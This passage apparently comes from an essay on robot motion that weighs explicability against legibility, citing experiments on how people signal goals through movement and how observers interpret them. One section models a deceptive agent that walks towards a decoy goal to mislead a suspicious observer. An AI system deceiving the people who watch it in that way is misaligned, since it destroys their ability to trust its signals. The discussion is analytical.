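| Extreme detour | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Even a 5% share for signalling restores much of the extreme detour's clarity, although the mild detour is still clearer. At 50%, the extreme detour is the clearest path and loses almost no explicability.

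Sreedharan and colleagues anticipate this argument. They agree that someone who knows an agent is trying to be legible may be more open to inefficient behaviour. But they reply that this knowledge adds a level of nested belief without eliminating M₀, since the observer now has to make sense of an agent that is reasoning about her beliefs.

They are right that M₀ remains. A robot spinning on the spot favours neither goal, so expecting a signal does little to help the observer explain the spin. She may also expect a different kind of signal from the one the robot uses.

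The nesting also makes planning harder. The robot has to predict what she thinks a signalling robot would do, which depends on what she thinks it expects her to infer. *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) points out that these layers could continue forever, but that such models get their predictive power from the first few. Miura and Zilberstein describe the general case as an interactive POMDP, in which agents reason about one another to a fixed depth. Researchers consider its complexity doubly exponential in the size of the problem. An OAMDP is easier to solve, but the designer has to write the observer's nested reasoning into her belief function beforehand.

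### How people signal through action

There is good evidence that people change their actions to make them easier to interpret. In Ho and colleagues' first experiment from 2016, 59 people moved through a grid with three possible goals. Some only had to reach the correct goal, while others had to show a partner where it was and earned a bonus if the partner did well. For two of the goals, people in the showing group took the route that better distinguished the goal from the others on an average of 1.82 of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 in the other group.

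The clearer route can be just as short. In the researchers' example, going up and then right covers the same distance as going right and then up, but it looks less like a trip to another goal. *Guiding Inference*, a later study, proposes that people often signal through efficient action alone, without the inefficiency that makes legible motion look odd. But people in the 2016 experiment also swerved more on the way to the third goal when they were showing, which the model did not predict.

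A second experiment, with 58 people, produced stranger behaviour. Each of three tile colours could be safe or lose participants points, and some participants had to show which were safe. They wandered across safe colours and returned to squares they had already visited an average of 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 for those only doing the task. However, they lost no points for the extra steps they took to signal.

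The 2020 paper reports an experiment in which signalling could lose participants points. Its 80 participants lost 1 point for every step and 10 for landing on a red tile. Green "jumper" tiles could carry them two squares instead of one, and did so three-quarters of the time if strong and a quarter of the time if weak. Some participants had to show a partner whether their jumpers were strong or weak. They jumped more often than the others, and the odds that a jump risked a red tile were about 2.7 times as high.

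A risky jump makes sense only for someone who expects it to work, so even a failed attempt can suggest that the jumper is strong. Ho and colleagues compared two models of the demonstrator, one assuming a partner who could infer intentions and the other a partner who learned only from where the jumps landed. Both predicted more jumping, but only the first predicted more risky jumping. The participants therefore seem to have expected their partners to infer what they were trying to do.

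People also signal in movements much like a robot's reach. Pezzulo, Donnarumma and Dindo (2013), in *Human Sensorimotor Communication*, model signalling as a trade-off between the drawback of departing from a normal movement and the benefit of being understood. They fitted the model to data from an earlier experiment in which two people had to grasp a bottle-like object together, at the top or the bottom, but only one of them knew which. That person reached higher than usual for the top and lower than usual for the bottom. The model fitted best when the amount of signalling changed during the reach. Pezzulo and colleagues suggest that people may stop signalling once their partner has understood, though the physical effort of an awkward movement could also explain the change.

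### Whether observers recognise the signal

A signal can help someone who is not expecting one. In the 2016 study, a standard learning algorithm learned the values of the tiles better from people who were showing them than from people who were simply doing the task, even though it assumes the demonstrator is simply doing the task. Pezzulo and colleagues' theory also does not require the observer to recognise a signal, though they point out that she could, because the movement departs from the most efficient path.

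In 2020, Ho and colleagues tested whether it helps observers to know that someone is communicating. Observers watched people who had been either showing the coloured-tile task or just doing it, and half the observers were told that their demonstrator was trying to communicate. Watching someone show the task multiplied the odds of a correct judgment by about 1.5. Being told about the communication multiplied them by only 1.14, but it raised observers' confidence by about as much as watching someone show the task did.

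With the jumper tiles, 320 observers again did much better with demonstrations meant to show something, but telling them about the communication made no difference (p = .90). Ho and colleagues suggest that there was little room for an effect because observers had only two possibilities to choose between, compared with eight combinations of safe and dangerous colours.

Butler and Markman's experiment with children, which Ho and colleagues use to test their model, is closer to the argument about explicability. While tidying up, an adult put a block on some paperclips, which stuck to it. The adult either pretended to drop the block, placed it there deliberately without comment, or said "Look, watch this" before placing it there. The children then got similar blocks that were not magnetic. Four-year-olds who had heard "watch this" tried harder to pick up paperclips with them than the other two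 groups, which did not detectably differ from each other. Three-year-olds did not show this pattern.

According to Ho and colleagues, putting the block on the paperclips looks like a random mistake if the adult only wants to tidy up. If the adult is communicating, the action has a purpose, and the child has more reason to think that the magnetism matters. The argument depends on the observer being able to explain the action in the second case but not in the first.

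People may make this change without being told. In *Movement as a message*, participants judged inefficient actions more likely to be communicative. But *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication* (Royka, Chen and colleagues, 2022) finds that people expect communicative movements to reveal that they have no external goal, as a wave does. A robot's exaggerated reach does have an external goal, but if it is too exaggerated, an observer might take it for a gesture and not realise that the robot is about to pick something up.

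The adult experiments measured whether observers drew the right conclusion, not whether they found the behaviour odd or suspected some other purpose. They therefore give more direct support to the claim that people use signals than to the claim that expecting signals makes a detour explicable. Researchers could test the second claim by repeating Sreedharan and colleagues' detour study, in which most people answered "neither coffee nor mail", and telling half the participants that the robot is trying to show them its goal. If that claim is right, fewer of those participants should answer "neither".

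### When the observer suspects a trick

An observer can expect an agent to signal its goal without trusting the signal. In Miura and Zilberstein's example, an observer who suspects manipulation may see an agent walk towards one goal, Y, and infer that it is after the other, X. This is a sensible defence against a deceptive agent, but it makes her misunderstand an honest agent that is going to Y.

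Suppose she thinks the agent is honest with probability h. An honest agent walks towards its true goal 90% of the time, and a deceptive one walks towards the other goal 90% of the time. If X and Y start out equally likely, then after she sees it walk towards Y,

P(Y) = 0.9h + 0.1(1 − h) = 0.1 + 0.8h

If h is 0.9, her belief in Y is 0.82. If h is 0.5, the walk doesn't change her belief, and if h is 0.2, her belief in Y falls to 0.26. A clearer signal would make this last case worse. If both kinds of agent followed their strategy 99% of the time, her belief would fall to about 0.21.

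Her suspicion does not affect explicability. Whatever h is, her models together give the walk towards Y a probability of 0.5, because an honest agent going to Y and a deceptive one going to X would both take it. She can explain the walk and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

The agent could try to correct for her suspicion by walking towards X when its goal is Y, but this fails if she expects that too. Exaggerating the movement does not help her decide whether to trust the agent, since athletes exaggerate both to inform teammates and to fool opponents. She needs some other reason to trust it, such as a shared task or a record of honest signals.

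### Seeing the same robot again

Such a record requires repeated encounters, which can also change what counts as odd. In their method for designing environments, Kulkarni and colleagues assume that an observer becomes less surprised as she sees the same odd behaviour again. Under the Bayesian definition, however, she becomes more suspicious each time if she carries her beliefs over. For the robot with the protruding arm, one detour lowered explicability to 0.59. A second identical detour would lower it to 0.18, and a third to 0.03.

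Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that surprise fades partly because the observer forms a new hypothesis that explains the behaviour, then uses it the next time. An observer watching a legible robot might decide that it swings wide to show where it is going, and she would then have learned to expect signals.

Ongchoco and Jara-Ettinger propose in *Beyond rationality* that people judge an agent's efficiency against a baseline for that particular agent. If so, an observer could get used to a robot that always swings wide. The swing would still be informative if its direction depended on the goal. If the robot swung to the right whatever its goal, the observer would learn to ignore the swing.

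Dragan and Srinivasa tested in 2014 how well people learn to expect a robot's motion, and Dragan describes the experiments in her thesis. In the first, 25 people watched 13 examples of HERB, the two-armed robot, reaching for a bottle in different places. Before and after the examples, they saw three possible reaches for each of several situations and picked the one they expected. They chose HERB's actual reach 62% of the time before the examples and 77% afterwards. They did not improve for bottle positions at the edges of the area, which the examples had not covered.

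The researchers then changed how HERB moved, so that it used its shoulder more and its wrist less than a person would. A new group picked the actual reach 34% of the time at first, about chance level, and 48% after the examples. When the more natural reach was among the options, people still chose it slightly more often than the one they had been watching. Showing 21 or 29 examples did not help.

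These results suggest that people can learn to expect unusual motion, but only up to a point. The conditions favoured learning, since participants saw a single task and were told to study how the robot moved, but HERB's motion was not meant to convey anything. A detour that reliably reveals the robot's goal might be easier to learn, because it has an obvious purpose. This would fit the tea-making study, in which people working with a robot tended to rate its legible reaches as more predictable than those designed to be predictable.

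Familiarity can also make people too trusting. In another experiment, 16 people stood as close to HERB as they thought safe while it reached. After watching examples of its motion, they stood about 7 inches closer on average, and half were close enough for the arm to hit them. Dragan concludes that less predictable motion may sometimes be safer.

### Whether the distinction survives

The argument that the distinction disappears is strongest when the observer is sure that the agent is signalling and expects it to choose the clearest path. If α is 10 and all her models except M₀ are of signalling agents, the extreme detour has an explicability of 0.99 and raises her belief in A to 0.99. The direct path has an explicability of only 0.14, because a signalling agent would hardly ever take it, and a robot that does take it looks broken to her. The detour is therefore the best path for both explicability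 and legibility.

The case that the distinction only moves up a level begins with the fact that explicability depends on whether the observer can account for the behaviour, while legibility depends on whether her account is true. Suppose the robot is heading for B but takes the extreme detour that signals A. For the observer who gives signalling a 50% share, the detour's explicability is 0.95, the same as if the robot were heading for A, but her belief in the true goal is 0.01. Expecting signals gives her more ways to account for what she sees, but does not guarantee that she will pick the right one.

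For the same observer, the direct path is still slightly more explicable than the extreme detour, and the detour is still much more legible. But the difference in explicability has shrunk from 0.51 to 0.03, so the robot loses very little explicability by signalling. It would lose more by using a signal she did not expect, so explicability and legibility could still conflict if that signal separated the goals better.

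The second case is stronger as a claim about the definitions, because a plausible explanation can be false whatever the observer expects. But the first is right that the conflict can be reduced in practice. If people learn what a robot's detours mean and have reason to trust them, the robot can show its goal without seeming to malfunction.
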